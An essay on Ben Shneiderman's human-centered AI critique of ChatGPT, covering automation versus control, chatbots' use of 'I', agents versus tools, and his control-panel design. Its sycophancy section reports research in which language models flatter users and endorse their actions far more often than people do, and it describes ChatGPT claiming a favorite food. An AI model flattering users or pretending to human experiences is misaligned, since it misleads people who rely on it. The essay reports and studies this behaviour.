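# Ben Shneiderman's response to ChatGPT and generative AI, 2023–2024

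## Shneiderman's human-centered AI and the arrival of ChatGPT

Ben Shneiderman is an American computer scientist and a founder of human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people use computers. He joined the University of Maryland in 1976 and is now an emeritus professor there. In 2023 and 2024 he wrote and spoke often about ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. He judged it by a view he had already developed for AI in general, that designers should build AI as powerful tools and keep people in control of them. He calls this approach human-centered AI (HCAI) and set it out at length in the book *Human-Centered AI*, which Oxford University Press published in February 2022.

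Shneiderman's opinion of an interface carries weight because many people use things he helped to invent. In 1982 he set out the principles of direct manipulation, a style of interface in which users act on visible objects and controls, see the effect at once and can undo it. He wanted it to replace typed commands. He also developed the clickable highlighted link, and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, credited a disk made with software from Shneiderman's laboratory as the source of his "hot spots". A chatbot looks like a partial return to typed commands, because its users type a request into an empty box and wait.

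He has had less influence in AI. He called human-centered AI (HCAI) "still a minority position" in *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"*, a circular in HCI International's newsletter that looked back on his two years of campaigning. He had posted a Wikipedia article on HCAI in February 2022, but an administrator removed it as "not really notable yet". Interest was growing, however. He counted 12 Google Scholar citations for HCAI in 2017 and 1,524 in 2022.

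### Two axes in place of one scale

Engineers had long described automation as a single scale, on which every increase in automation reduces human control. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The Society of Automotive Engineers used the same kind of scale for self-driving cars, from level 0 to level 5.

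Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argued that more automation need not reduce human control. The two are separate, so a designer can aim for a high level of both. He admitted that his own textbook had repeated the older idea of a trade-off. In a set of slides, Shneiderman (2021) showed that the textbook's motto had changed from "Balancing automation & human control" in 1986 to "Ensuring human control while increasing automation" in 2016.

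Two axes give four quadrants. In June 2024 he placed eight familiar devices in them during a talk to a learned society in Washington, D.C., whose secretary recorded the placements in PSW Science's *Human-Centered AI* (2024):

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | bicycle, piano | elevator, digital camera |
| Low human control | music box, landmine | airbag, pacemaker |

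Shneiderman recommends the upper right for complex, poorly understood tasks that people carry out in changing circumstances, not for every machine. People ride bicycles and play the piano for the pleasure of getting better at it, and automation would spoil that. An airbag has to open before a person could react, so its makers must design, test and monitor it carefully beforehand.

An example in the same 2020 paper shows how the designer of a single product can choose among the quadrants. A hospital can give a patient morphine through a drip that delivers a fixed dose, which involves little automation and little control. It can let a machine vary the dose by time of day and sensor readings, although no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels. It can give the patient a trigger, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. Or it can combine the trigger with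 sensors and machine learning that adjust the dose to the patient and the disease, while staff in a control center monitor hundreds of such devices. Shneiderman prefers this last design.

Shneiderman also warns against excess on either axis. His standard example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers left an automatic flight-control system out of the user manual and did not train pilots to switch it off. Two crashes killed 346 people. Interlocks prevent excessive human control, such as the one that stops a homeowner from opening a self-cleaning oven above 600°F. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a scholarly overview, treats the separation of the two axes as his key insight and includes both warnings.

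The framework is weak on measurement. Neither axis has a unit, and Shneiderman himself named objective measures of control and autonomy as work still to do. Without them, a device's position depends on which decisions one thinks matter to its users. He places the elevator high on human control because it shows passengers which floor it has reached, lights the button they pressed and gives firefighters an override. But a passenger chooses little besides the floor, so someone else could reasonably place the elevator much nearer the airbag.

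### What the camera does and what the photographer does

The digital camera is a better argument because Shneiderman (2022) breaks the job into parts in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, an essay for the US National Academy of Engineering. The camera's algorithms set the aperture, color balance and focus, and reduce blur from shaking hands. The photographer chooses the composition, the zoom and the moment to shoot.

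A phone camera divides control between the user and the automation. The screen previews the picture before the user takes it, and the preview changes smoothly as the user moves or zooms. The user can choose a mode, such as portrait or panorama, and can turn the flash on or off or leave it to the camera. Afterwards the user can crop the picture or change its brightness and contrast. Sometimes the automation mistakenly focuses on a nearby bush and blurs the person standing behind it. A user who knows how can tap the person's face on the screen to move the focus there. These are again examples of direct manipulation, in which the object is visible and actions have immediate effects that are easy to undo.

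One can object that the old trade-off between human control and automation survives inside each part of the job. Either the camera or the photographer sets the focus, and the device scores high on both axes only because the camera does some parts and the photographer does others. I can't think of a passage in which Shneiderman denies this.

He accepts it in his essay, where he advises deciding the degree of control task by task. The two axes are a further reminder that automating one part need not take the other parts away from the user.

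A second objection is that few people will learn the controls. Ben Dickson reported this objection in The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022), along with Shneiderman's answer that good interface design can deal with it. Tapping to refocus is a fair test of that answer because it helps only users who know the feature exists.

### Four design metaphors

Shneiderman thinks that the comparisons designers carry in their heads shape what they build. He rejects the computer as teammate or collaborator and offers four replacements, which he also named in the abstract for HCI International's *T19 Distinguished Tutorial* (2023):

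- A supertool lets people do what they could not do alone, while they direct it and answer for the result. A navigation app proposes routes and the driver picks one.
- A tele-bot is a machine that a person operates, often at a distance, such as a surgical robot.
- A control center lets people supervise a large automated system, as air traffic controllers do.
- An active appliance does a job without imitating the person who used to do it. A cash machine looks nothing like a bank teller.

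Parts of this were familiar to specialists. The reviewer in the *Book Review* of HFES, the professional society of human-factors researchers, noted that control centers recur throughout the 2022 book and that the field had already done much research on transparency, the idea that a supervisor should understand what the automation is doing and why.

### The first verdict on ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. It uses a large language model (LLM), which developers train on large amounts of text to generate text. ChatGPT is harder to divide into parts than a camera. The same text box takes requests for a recipe, a poem or a legal summary, and the model fills in whatever the user left open, including length, tone and facts.

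Shneiderman first responded to ChatGPT in the weekly notes he had been emailing to colleagues since March 2021. His readership grew from a few dozen to more than 3,000 subscribers by spring 2023, when he had written 100 notes totaling about 120,000 words. Each note drew between 5 and 20 replies, and he summarized the interesting disagreements in the next one after letting the respondents edit or withdraw their comments. The 56th note discussed GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and the 83rd discussed ChatGPT. The 83rd would have gone out around the end of December 2022, a month after the chatbot's release, based on a weekly schedule and the 101st note's due date of 3 May 2023.

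He summed up his position in the 101st note, which HCI International published in advance. He found ChatGPT "impressive as a supertool to amplify human performance", but agreed that it needed stronger protections, including guardrails, oversight and regulation, to prevent abusive language, fabrications and hallucinations (false or invented content presented as fact). He sided with those who wanted to pause its dissemination while development continued. He also believed that better user interfaces would help people get what they wanted from it.

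This recollection dates from some four months after the event and covers the GPT-3 and ChatGPT discussions together, so it is firm evidence of what Shneiderman thought in spring 2023 but weaker evidence of what he wrote in December. He also seems to have formed part of the verdict in conversation, since he wrote that he "agreed" and "sided with" others on protections and the pause. He presented the point about interfaces as his own belief and cited no experiment to support it.

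The camera example helps explain why he wanted protections as well as a better interface. A photographer can see on the screen that the focus is wrong, but a reader may not notice an invented fact in a fluent paragraph because it looks like any other fact. A reader who doesn't notice the error has no reason to use an override, however well placed it is.

His opinion has changed little since. The abstract for a talk he gave in Sydney, UNSW's *Generative AI* (2025), describes generative AI products as "startlingly impressive, but alarmingly flawed". In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (March 2026), Shneiderman still classed AI as a tool or supertool. By then he was also proposing a control panel for ChatGPT, and had slowed to publishing about one note every three weeks.

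### His own words and other people's summaries

The notes, together with Shneiderman's papers, slides and essays, are the best evidence of what he thinks. Another source is his email debate with Michael Muller on anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human traits to things that are not human, which appeared on Medium in 2023. He also continued to give talks and interviews, including a talk in Chicago on 17 January 2023 (University of Chicago, *Human-Centered AI*, 2023) and a 22-minute podcast interview that April (Metacast, *Ben Shneiderman, "Human-Centered AI" (Oxford UP, 2022)*, 2023).

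Press reports mix Shneiderman's words with those of reporters. Dickson's article quotes him in places, but its warning that language models create the illusion that user controls are unnecessary is Dickson's own. The University of Maryland news story *Accountants to the AI rescue* (2023) only paraphrases his view on auditing language models.

The minutes of the June 2024 talk need the most care because Scott Mathews, the society's recording secretary, wrote them in his own words. They are the fullest account of how Shneiderman presented generative AI to a general audience that year, including his objection to chatbots that call themselves "I". Mathews wrote that Shneiderman introduced the concept of "balancing" automation with human control, but Shneiderman had dropped that word from his textbook's motto. The minutes also list "Super Powers" and "Tele-Actions", where Shneiderman's abstract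 for the same evening has supertools and tele-bots.

According to the PSW Science minutes, a viewer suggested that humans might provide the goals and let AI handle the details. Shneiderman objected that in digital photography the human handles the details and can always override the camera. Two years earlier, however, he had written that users are usually happy to leave aperture and focus to the algorithms. He may have been thinking of the override or of editing after the shot, but the secretary's one-sentence summary is too brief to tell. On other points the minutes closely match his own writing. Asked whether AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons, he disagreed and listed the threats he did recognize, which were malicious actors, biased training data and flawed software. He had used nearly the same list to describe the aims of his email group.

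## Should a chatbot say "I"?

In 2023 GPT-4, which OpenAI had just added to ChatGPT, refused a request with the words "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request." Shneiderman cited this refusal in *On AI Anthropomorphism*, his email debate on Medium with Michael Muller of IBM, and proposed a replacement stating that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to answer "requests like this one". The debate dates from that spring, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March and Shneiderman mentioned the debate in a note that HCI International published before 3 May. A reader's published excerpts omit the speakers' names, so some remarks are attributed by their content, such as Muller's references to his own prototype and Shneiderman's to his textbook.

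The original refusal reads like a personal inability. The rewrite presents the limit as a decision and names the company that made it. It also makes clear the limit covers a whole class of requests, so the user has no reason to take it personally. It leaves out the reason for the limit and any way to appeal.

OpenAI also influenced ChatGPT's wording. In *‘I can’t answer that’*, a Fortune article from that February, Kopytoff (2023) reported that ChatGPT was supposed to give this reply to requests for pornography.

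Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests by mistake, and the rewritten sentence would then wrongly describe the refusal as a policy. The user would still know which company to complain to.

### The argument, premise by premise

Shneiderman's case against "I" comes down to four claims:

- People and organizations bear responsibility, and machines do not.
- A machine that says "I" suggests that it is someone who could bear it.
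- The suggestion misleads users and hides the makers.
- Designers who copy human conversation neglect what computers do better than people.

Shneiderman saw little harm in owners talking about their boats, cars and Roombas as if they were people, but he objected when designers did the same with machines. A sailor who calls a boat "she" has chosen the word and knows what a boat is, whereas a designer who makes a chatbot say "I" makes that choice for every user.

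Muller argued against the sharp line between people and machines. He thought that social presence comes in degrees, and his main example was dogs. People give sheepdogs and hunting dogs tasks and coordinate with them over long distances. The dogs have goals of their own, and sometimes they change our minds. Muller put chatbots well below dogs, with no goals, intentions or minds, but he thought they still had a convincing social presence.

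This doesn't affect the claim about responsibility. Shneiderman was willing to call intelligence a continuum, but said that responsibility is "more binary". The dog example rather supports his claim, because nobody holds a sheepdog liable when it kills a neighbor's sheep.

Muller separated the language model from the user interface on top of it. He wrote that the model is probably a "we" because it contains material taken without consent from hundreds of thousands of people. He thought the interface may be an "I" because that style of interaction seems to work for us. He guessed that Shneiderman would prefer "it".

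On whether such interfaces mislead users, Muller cited the Programmer's Assistant, an IBM prototype that put a personified interface on a language model. He reported that none of its users took it for more than a "smart toaster", though a very helpful one. But Muller was assessing his own product, and programmers are probably among the hardest people to fool. He also said he would support strict regulation of AI that feigns humanness to fool people. Both men opposed deception but disagreed about whether a chatbot's use of "I" is deceptive.

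They also disagreed about why people had rejected earlier chatbots. Muller blamed poor service, because the older systems matched each request to a fixed set of "intents" and often matched it badly. He doubted that anyone left because of a pronoun. Shneiderman conceded that the success of Siri and Alexa, which both say "I", supported Muller's position. He also allowed that most users don't notice whether an interface is written around "I" or "you", although some strongly dislike "I" and some feel empowered by "you". This is awkward for his view that "I" deceives people. Wording can influence people who don't notice it, but he would need evidence that it does so here.

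Shneiderman argued that designers who imitate people neglect computers' other abilities, which would be a problem even if "I" fooled nobody. He took this claim from Lewis Mumford, the historian of technology, who called "the realistic mechanical imitation" of a person or animal the most ineffective kind of machine. Wheels and jet engines, for example, don't imitate any part of the human body. Computers can fill a large screen with visual information, but a designer set on conversation may never think of using that ability. Shneiderman's harshest example was Tesla. Elon Musk ruled out radar and lidar over his engineers' objections, reasoning that the cars should use only video because human drivers use only their eyes. Shneiderman called this a deadly design mistake.

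*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that general-purpose chatbots are displacing specialized systems across the industry. Removing "I" would do little about these concerns, because the chatbot would still produce a column of text. Mumford's point supports building a different interface, which is a much larger change than rewording a refusal.

### Experiments on first-person wording

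*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the pronoun itself. In the study, 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 interacted with a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered either in text alone or in text with speech. People rated the information as more accurate and less risky when the model used "I", but only in one context. Speech had a broader effect, raising both the accuracy ratings and the degree to which people saw the system as human-like.

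In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same design to compare 1,530 adults from four generations. Speech again had a consistent effect. Google Research's published summary reports no across-the-board effect of the first person, and the generations did not differ in how they responded to the cues.

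These results are evidence against the view that a chatbot's use of "I" is a major part of what misleads people. They are weaker evidence against Shneiderman's actual proposal, because his rewrite names OpenAI, while the experiments used "the system" and included no version that identified the maker. The experiments also measured trust and human-likeness, whereas his main concern is whom people hold responsible.

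Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did ask about responsibility in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Their 815 American participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read articles that described AI in human terms, such as how models "think", and others read the same articles with those terms edited out. In one set of questions, participants read about a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility.

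The human terms made little difference. When the researchers pooled articles on language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favored no effect on the ranking of developers and was inconclusive on the rankings of users and of the AI.

A fifth group of 97 people read alarming articles about AI risk, to check that reading could change opinions at all. They came away with a much worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, but their rankings of users and developers hardly changed either. Perhaps no short reading changes people's ideas about blame, in which case the experiment was a weak test of the premise that matters most to Shneiderman. The experiment was also about how journalists and companies describe AI, whereas he was objecting to the words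 in a chatbot's own output.

There is some evidence that chatbots draw blame away from their makers. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that responsibility looks more ambiguous when people say a system "decided" than when they say a company configured, tested and deployed it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) reports that when researchers showed people a chatbot whose reasoning was opaque, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. In earlier research on manipulative design in ordinary interfaces, users overwhelmingly blamed the company. The difference fits Shneiderman's fear, though the numbers are small and the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the pronoun.

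However, not everyone is confused. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, about 30% of participants described chatbots as machines without consciousness, incapable of real understanding or moral responsibility.

If the pronoun has little effect, other cues may matter more. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, varied the warmth, competence and empathy of chatbots across more than 2,000 interactions with 115 people. Warmth and cognitive empathy, the appearance of understanding what someone thinks and feels, predicted how human the chatbot seemed, but competence did not. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) suggests that the interface may also contribute, because people take turns with a chatbot in the same kind of window they use to text their friends, and it shows artificial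 "thinking" delays. The paper makes a design argument and reports no experiment, but the cues it identifies would remain even if chatbots were barred from saying "I".

### Flattery in a friendly or a neutral voice

In March 2026 Shneiderman pointed his readers to *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study in *Science* on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users or agree with them too much. The researchers found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

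In one study, 804 people imagined themselves as someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They read a reply that either took their side or criticized them, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. In another, 801 people read AI-generated replies in the neutral style, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written theirs. In the last, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

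| Experiment | Felt more "in the right" after flattery | Less willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, style varied | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 43% | 21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 25% | 10% |

The percentages compare flattery with criticism. There was no neutral condition, so how much each contributed to the gap is unknown.

The style of the reply had no significant effect on either outcome, and Cheng and colleagues concluded that changes of style are unlikely to work as a remedy. The researchers deliberately varied warmth and informality but not the use of "I", so the result does not show whether the pronoun matters. The preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes sample replies to a man who announced his wife's pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who had just had a miscarriage. The one that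 reassures him opens with "Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong" and never uses "I", while the friendly reply that criticizes him uses it several times.

People trusted the flattering reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but the stated source made no difference to how much it swayed them. Shneiderman's note also passed on an article about new laws in California and New York that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Given the flattery finding, such disclosure may correct people's beliefs about a chatbot without reducing its influence on them.

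Shneiderman was most interested in the finding that flattery made users less willing to accept responsibility for their actions. This is a different responsibility from the one in his debate with Muller. The participants were judging their own conduct in a quarrel, whereas he had objected that "I" obscures who is responsible for the machine.

### Can a chatbot give emotional support?

At Shneiderman's June 2024 talk in Washington, an audience member predicted that AI would one day give him affection, attention, encouragement and love. According to the PSW Science minutes, Shneiderman replied that he did not believe AI would provide emotional or social support effectively.

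Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported talking to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from one. These figures show demand for such advice but not whether it helped.

If "effective" means that people feel supported, Shneiderman's doubt looks mistaken. Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth and cognitive empathy predicted how close people felt to a chatbot, and that personal topics such as relationship advice strengthened the connection.

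If it means that people's relationships go better, the sycophancy study gives him some support. Participants rated the flattering replies as higher quality and said they were more likely to come back. But when those who had read flattering replies wrote to the other person in the dispute, only 50% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical reply. The 75% figure is also slight evidence against him, since a chatbot willing to disagree may help someone make up with a friend. None of these experiments followed people through months of use.

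### The companies' reasons

Shneiderman restated his view in December 2025 to the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill. In *Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use ‘I’?*, Hill (2025) wrote that her eight-year-old daughter had asked ChatGPT, in voice mode, about its favorite food. ChatGPT said pizza and called it perfect for sharing with friends. "It's entertaining," Shneiderman said of chatbots with favorite things. "But it's a deceit." He called the wish to build machines that seem human a "zombie idea", meaning one that won't die.

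Hill put the same question to two competitors, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Both first said they had no real experience of food, and Gemini answered that data is "my primary source of 'nutrition.'" That answer uses a first-person pronoun without deceiving anyone, and the pizza answer would still be false without "I". The deceit Shneiderman complained of is mostly the claim to eat and have friends, which a rule about pronouns would not reliably prevent.

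Sherry Turkle, an MIT psychologist who has studied attachment to machines for decades, made nearly the same point to Hill. She thought the problem was chatbots' performance of empathy rather than their use of "I". The experiments on warmth also suggest this.

Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, gave several reasons for a human-like manner. One was that "I" is simply how anything that speaks refers to itself. But an elevator can announce the third floor without referring to itself. Another was that models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they have a better model of being a human than of being a tool. This may explain why chatbots say "I" by default, but developers can train against it. In lecture slides at Stanford University, Myra Cheng, the lead researcher on the sycophancy study, described doing this by training the model on pairs of answers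 in which the preferred one is less human-like. For "how old are you?", the preferred answer is that AI has no physical form, and the rejected one is "i am 30 years old".

Askell's best argument is that a tool has no judgment or ethics, so it may not push back against a dangerous request. "Your spanner's never like, 'This shouldn't be built,'" she said. A self-cleaning oven stays locked when it is too hot, without needing a personality, because its makers foresaw that one danger. But people bring a general chatbot requests that nobody listed in advance, and the model needs something like judgment to deal with them. This is a good reason to give a chatbot values, but a weaker reason to make it talk about itself, since it can push back without saying "I", as in "this design will collapse under load."

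Companies also have a financial reason to make chatbots charming. Lionel Robert, who studies robots at the University of Michigan, told Hill that a company selling a robot that jokes and smiles will beat one selling a plain robot. OpenAI's Laurentia Romaniuk had posted about the hours her team spent on ChatGPT's "EQ", or emotional intelligence.

Shneiderman answered with the example of Tillie the All-Time Teller, a blond woman whose portrait some banks put on their cash machines in the 1970s to reassure nervous customers. He said Tillie didn't last because people didn't need a cash machine to pretend to be human. The example applies well to tasks like withdrawing cash, which customers want to finish quickly, but hardly to someone who opens a chatbot because they want to talk. By the time of the article, chatbots that say "I" had hundreds of millions of users.

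### Three hard cases

Under Shneiderman's rule, designers must have the machine either state who is responsible for it or respond in a machine-like way. How well that works depends on what the chatbot is doing.

The rule works best for refusals, because they usually reflect a company's policy and the user may want to know which company's. The usual objection is that the result is clumsy. Cooperman (2026), in *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, an essay in a Washington University magazine, put the question to ChatGPT, which generated stiff examples such as "This language model cannot answer that" in place of "I don't know". Cooperman instead dropped the speaker and wrote "Not an answerable question here". This is short and natural, but it leaves out OpenAI, which Shneiderman's rewrite was meant to name.

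Removing "I" from a recommendation can improve it. "The train costs $40 less and takes 20 minutes longer" gives a traveler reasons they can check and leaves the choice to them, which "I'd take the train" doesn't. But "The train is the best option" also avoids the pronoun, and it sounds more authoritative than "I think the train is best". This could do harm, because flattery in the sycophancy study had a stronger effect on people who saw its source as objective. The researchers didn't test whether impersonal wording makes a chatbot seem more objective, but a designer who follows Shneiderman's rule should check.

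Reports of actions are the hardest case, because here "I" can carry information. In an example from Cooperman's exchange with ChatGPT, a navigation system announces "I have recalculated the route". "Route recalculated" would lose nothing, since only one thing in the car could have done it. But suppose a chatbot with access to someone's files reports "I deleted 14 files". The machine-like version, "14 files were deleted", is less informative because it leaves open whether the chatbot, a colleague or another program deleted them. A better report would give the product's name, the time and the instruction it was following: "ChatGPT deleted 14 files at 3:02 p.m., after you asked it to clear old drafts."

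## Tools under user control, not agents

Shneiderman wants software that gives people more choices. He objects to agents because they take a goal from the user, then choose and carry out the steps themselves. For example, when someone asks ChatGPT to clear out old drafts and it deletes 14 files, the software has chosen the steps. His objection applies however the chatbot reports the deletion.

Four words recur in this dispute, and they differ in who sets the goal and who chooses the steps:

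| | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user | The user | Hammer |
| Supertool | The user | The software does some and proposes others; the user picks and can override | Navigation app |
| Agent | The user | The software | Program that clears out old drafts |
| Teammate | Both sides share it | Each chooses its own and adjusts to the other | Search dog and handler |

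Supertools and agents differ by degree, since even a supertool such as a navigation app works out every turn. In a review of the dispute, *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, McCarthy (2024) quotes a rule for using supertools: "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". A driver using the app sees the routes before choosing one, while someone who hands a job to an agent usually sees the steps it took only afterwards, if at all.

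### The 1997 debate with Pattie Maes

Shneiderman was already having this argument in early 1997, when he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences. A magazine printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

Maes's agents learned a user's interests, took the initiative and kept running while the user did something else. One of them, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A seller could tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9 and hold firm for most of two months, and it would haggle with buyers or their agents. Another, Letizia, watched what a person read on the web and looked ahead for pages they might like. Kasbah's users stated their goal exactly, but Letizia had to guess its users' goals as well as choose how to meet them.

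Shneiderman demonstrated displays that users explore for themselves. His best example plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long officials took to decide on their treatment. His team thought the strange yellow lines on the plot were a bug, but they came from drug raids in which the police had brought in many young people on the same day and on the same charge. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. His argument was good in 1997, but it is weaker now that a user can ask a language model to look for anything odd.

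Maes replied that she didn't want to do some tasks herself, however good the interface. She would take her car to a mechanic even if it had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, and she didn't mind giving up control over the details if the job turned out more or less well. She also thought that designers couldn't keep adding sliders, because computers were becoming too complex and their users too untrained. But she saw agents as a complement to direct manipulation, and wanted users to be able to bypass them. She had deliberately worked on problems where mistakes, such as suggesting the wrong web page, did little harm.

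Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that software could adapt freely "below the table", as when a computer selects where on a disk to store a file, as long as what the user saw stayed predictable. By the end the two were close on design but further apart on responsibility. He thought talk of autonomous agents undermined responsibility. She agreed that people should answer for their agents, but didn't see why this was a problem with agents in particular rather than with software in general.

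### From responsibility to control

Shneiderman thinks responsibility requires control. In an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, he wrote that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do, "because they, not the machines, are responsible" (Shneiderman, 2021). He has also told a colleague that only people have intentions.

His other premise, which also underlies his case against chatbots that imitate people, is that computers and people differ in kind. In his keynote slides, Shneiderman credited computers with huge databases and superhuman sensors, and people with passion, empathy, humility and intuition. He concludes that software should expand what users can choose to do and leave the choice to them. For older people at home, for example, he would rather build small dishwashers into or beside the dinner table than send a robot to collect the plates.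 He thinks the robot would erode their agency, though people who can no longer lift a plate might disagree.

An accident at one of the 1997 debates illustrates the premise about responsibility. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using that camera to photograph the event, and almost every picture came out blurred because he didn't know that it focused on whatever was in the center. Shneiderman divided the blame among Wexelblat, himself for not giving instructions, and the manufacturer for poor feedback, and assigned none to the camera.

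I find this convincing about blame, but it doesn't show that people should choose the steps. A restaurant owner is responsible for the food without deciding how the cook chops the onions. To take that responsibility, the owner needs to know roughly what the kitchen will do and be able to check it and stop it. An agent could in principle allow all three, which is more or less what Maes said.

In his 2022 essay for the National Academy of Engineering, Shneiderman distinguished between control over different time frames. A thermostat runs the heating from minute to minute, and the homeowner sets the temperature for the day. NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles by themselves, while controllers on Earth choose the destinations and deal with equipment failures. The rover in Shneiderman's own example is an agent during each drive, because it picks its own path to a goal its controllers set.

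### Endsley's question about the future

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, debated the teammate metaphor with Shneiderman by email, and he quoted the exchange in his spring 2023 note for HCI International. She agreed that he was quite right "with today's technology", because AI lacked the qualities of a teammate, but she thought the open question was whether teaming with AI would become possible or desirable, and what capabilities it would require.

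McCarthy's review cites a demanding list of such capabilities from Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass. By their criteria, teammates share a goal and a mental model of the task, know their roles, trust each other, put the group's needs before their own and see their dependence on each other as good. McCarthy sees no reason to think AI's shortcomings here are fundamental. He also reports two complaints against Shneiderman's side. One is that its standard examples, such as cameras and navigation devices, are too simple to represent complex work that people and machines do in parallel. The other is that a teammate need not resemble a person, since people have long worked in teams with dogs that hunt or detect bombs.

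The example of dogs is a fair answer to the charge that the word "teammate" leads designers to copy people. But like Muller's example of sheepdogs, it doesn't address the premise about responsibility. Better technology could settle Endsley's question about what AI can do without settling Shneiderman's question about who is liable.

### Who handles the details?

During Shneiderman's PSW Science talk in June 2024, a viewer suggested that people provide the goals and AI handle the details, which describes an agent. Shneiderman answered with the example of photography, but the minutes contain a better reason to reject the suggestion. Earlier in the talk, he had shown several AI-generated pictures and said that many had required considerable human input. Someone who asks for a harbor at dusk may realize only after seeing the picture that they wanted fewer boats and colder light. They work out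 the goal by adjusting the details, so software that decides the details also decides part of the goal.

This applies to some tasks more than others. People learn what they want while working on a picture, a eulogy or a kitchen plan, but few drivers would learn what they want from the order in which a mechanic tightens an engine's bolts. The refusal, as the secretary recorded it, was too broad to fit the thermostat or the rovers. A narrower rule would fit all of these cases: the software may handle a detail as long as the user can find it and change it.

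### A control panel for ChatGPT

Shneiderman called for better interfaces to ChatGPT in spring 2023 but didn't describe one. By March 2025, he had proposed control panels with which users "get what they want more easily and more often", in the abstract for his talk at UNSW in Sydney. He presented a design in a conference keynote on 23 March 2026 and published the mock-up that April in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (Shneiderman, 2026).

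The mock-up keeps the text box. Above it is the question "What do you want?" with two sample requests, one for a job application and one for a coming-of-age story about a teenage boy in Seattle in 1960. Below it are four columns of choices, each with a "See more" option:

| Column | Some of the choices |
|---|---|
| Goal | fiction, journalism, resume, poetry, speech |
| Style | academic, concise, conversational, humorous |
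| Tone | authoritative, optimistic, sarcastic, flowery |
| Format | paragraphs, bullet list, sonnet, dialog |

Suppose a user types the Seattle request and picks fiction, conversational, optimistic and dialog. The story comes out too sweet, so she changes "optimistic" to "sarcastic" and leaves the rest alone. With an empty text box, she would have had to think of asking for a tone. People find it easier to pick an option they can see than to remember that it exists, a principle designers call recognition over recall. Shneiderman says that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about, though he cites no source.

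The other principle is that actions should be easy to reverse, so that people can experiment without fear of spoiling something. In FilmFinder, a film database that Shneiderman showed in 1997, a user who moved a slider back saw the same films again within a tenth of a second. Actions are harder to reverse in a control panel for a language model, because the user directly manipulates the request and not the story. The model takes longer, rewrites the whole text, and can produce a different story from identical settings. If the user returns to "optimistic", she won't recover her first draft unless the interface has saved it.

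Shneiderman's examples of successful panels are sites for shopping and for booking restaurants, flights and hotels. Every restaurant booking needs just a date, a time and a number of guests, but people ask chatbots about anything, and a panel offering a choice between a sonnet and a dialog wouldn't help someone with a sore knee. Shneiderman proposes following up with further panels customized to the user's needs, in which AI sets defaults and makes recommendations.

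Shneiderman's 2026 design starts with a typed request in natural language and lets AI recommend some of the choices, which brings him close to Maes's position. In 1997 she imagined an agent that learned a person's taste and highlighted parts of the FilmFinder display, and he told the same audience that natural-language interaction had not been a success. His design is a sensible compromise, but it means that software helps decide which options people see.

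The paper reports no user test, though Shneiderman believes such an interface would lead more people to take on ambitious tasks and would turn experts into "SuperExperts". He held the other side to a stricter standard in 1997, when he ended his case with "Please, please, please do your studies" and asked for results from real users doing real tasks. The measures he named then would suit the panel: how long people take to learn it, how fast they work, how many errors they make and how much they remember later. A trial could give the same writing tasks to people with the panel and people with an empty box. I expect the panel would help beginners most, but it might slow down people who already know what to type and nudge everyone towards the tones and formats on the list.

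### Two replies from search researchers

Shneiderman's paper also includes reactions from Chirag Shah and Ryen White, who study information seeking and whose work on agents he had discussed in the keynote. Before the conference, Shneiderman told Shah that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)", and that the word "agent" had elevated computers to be like humans.

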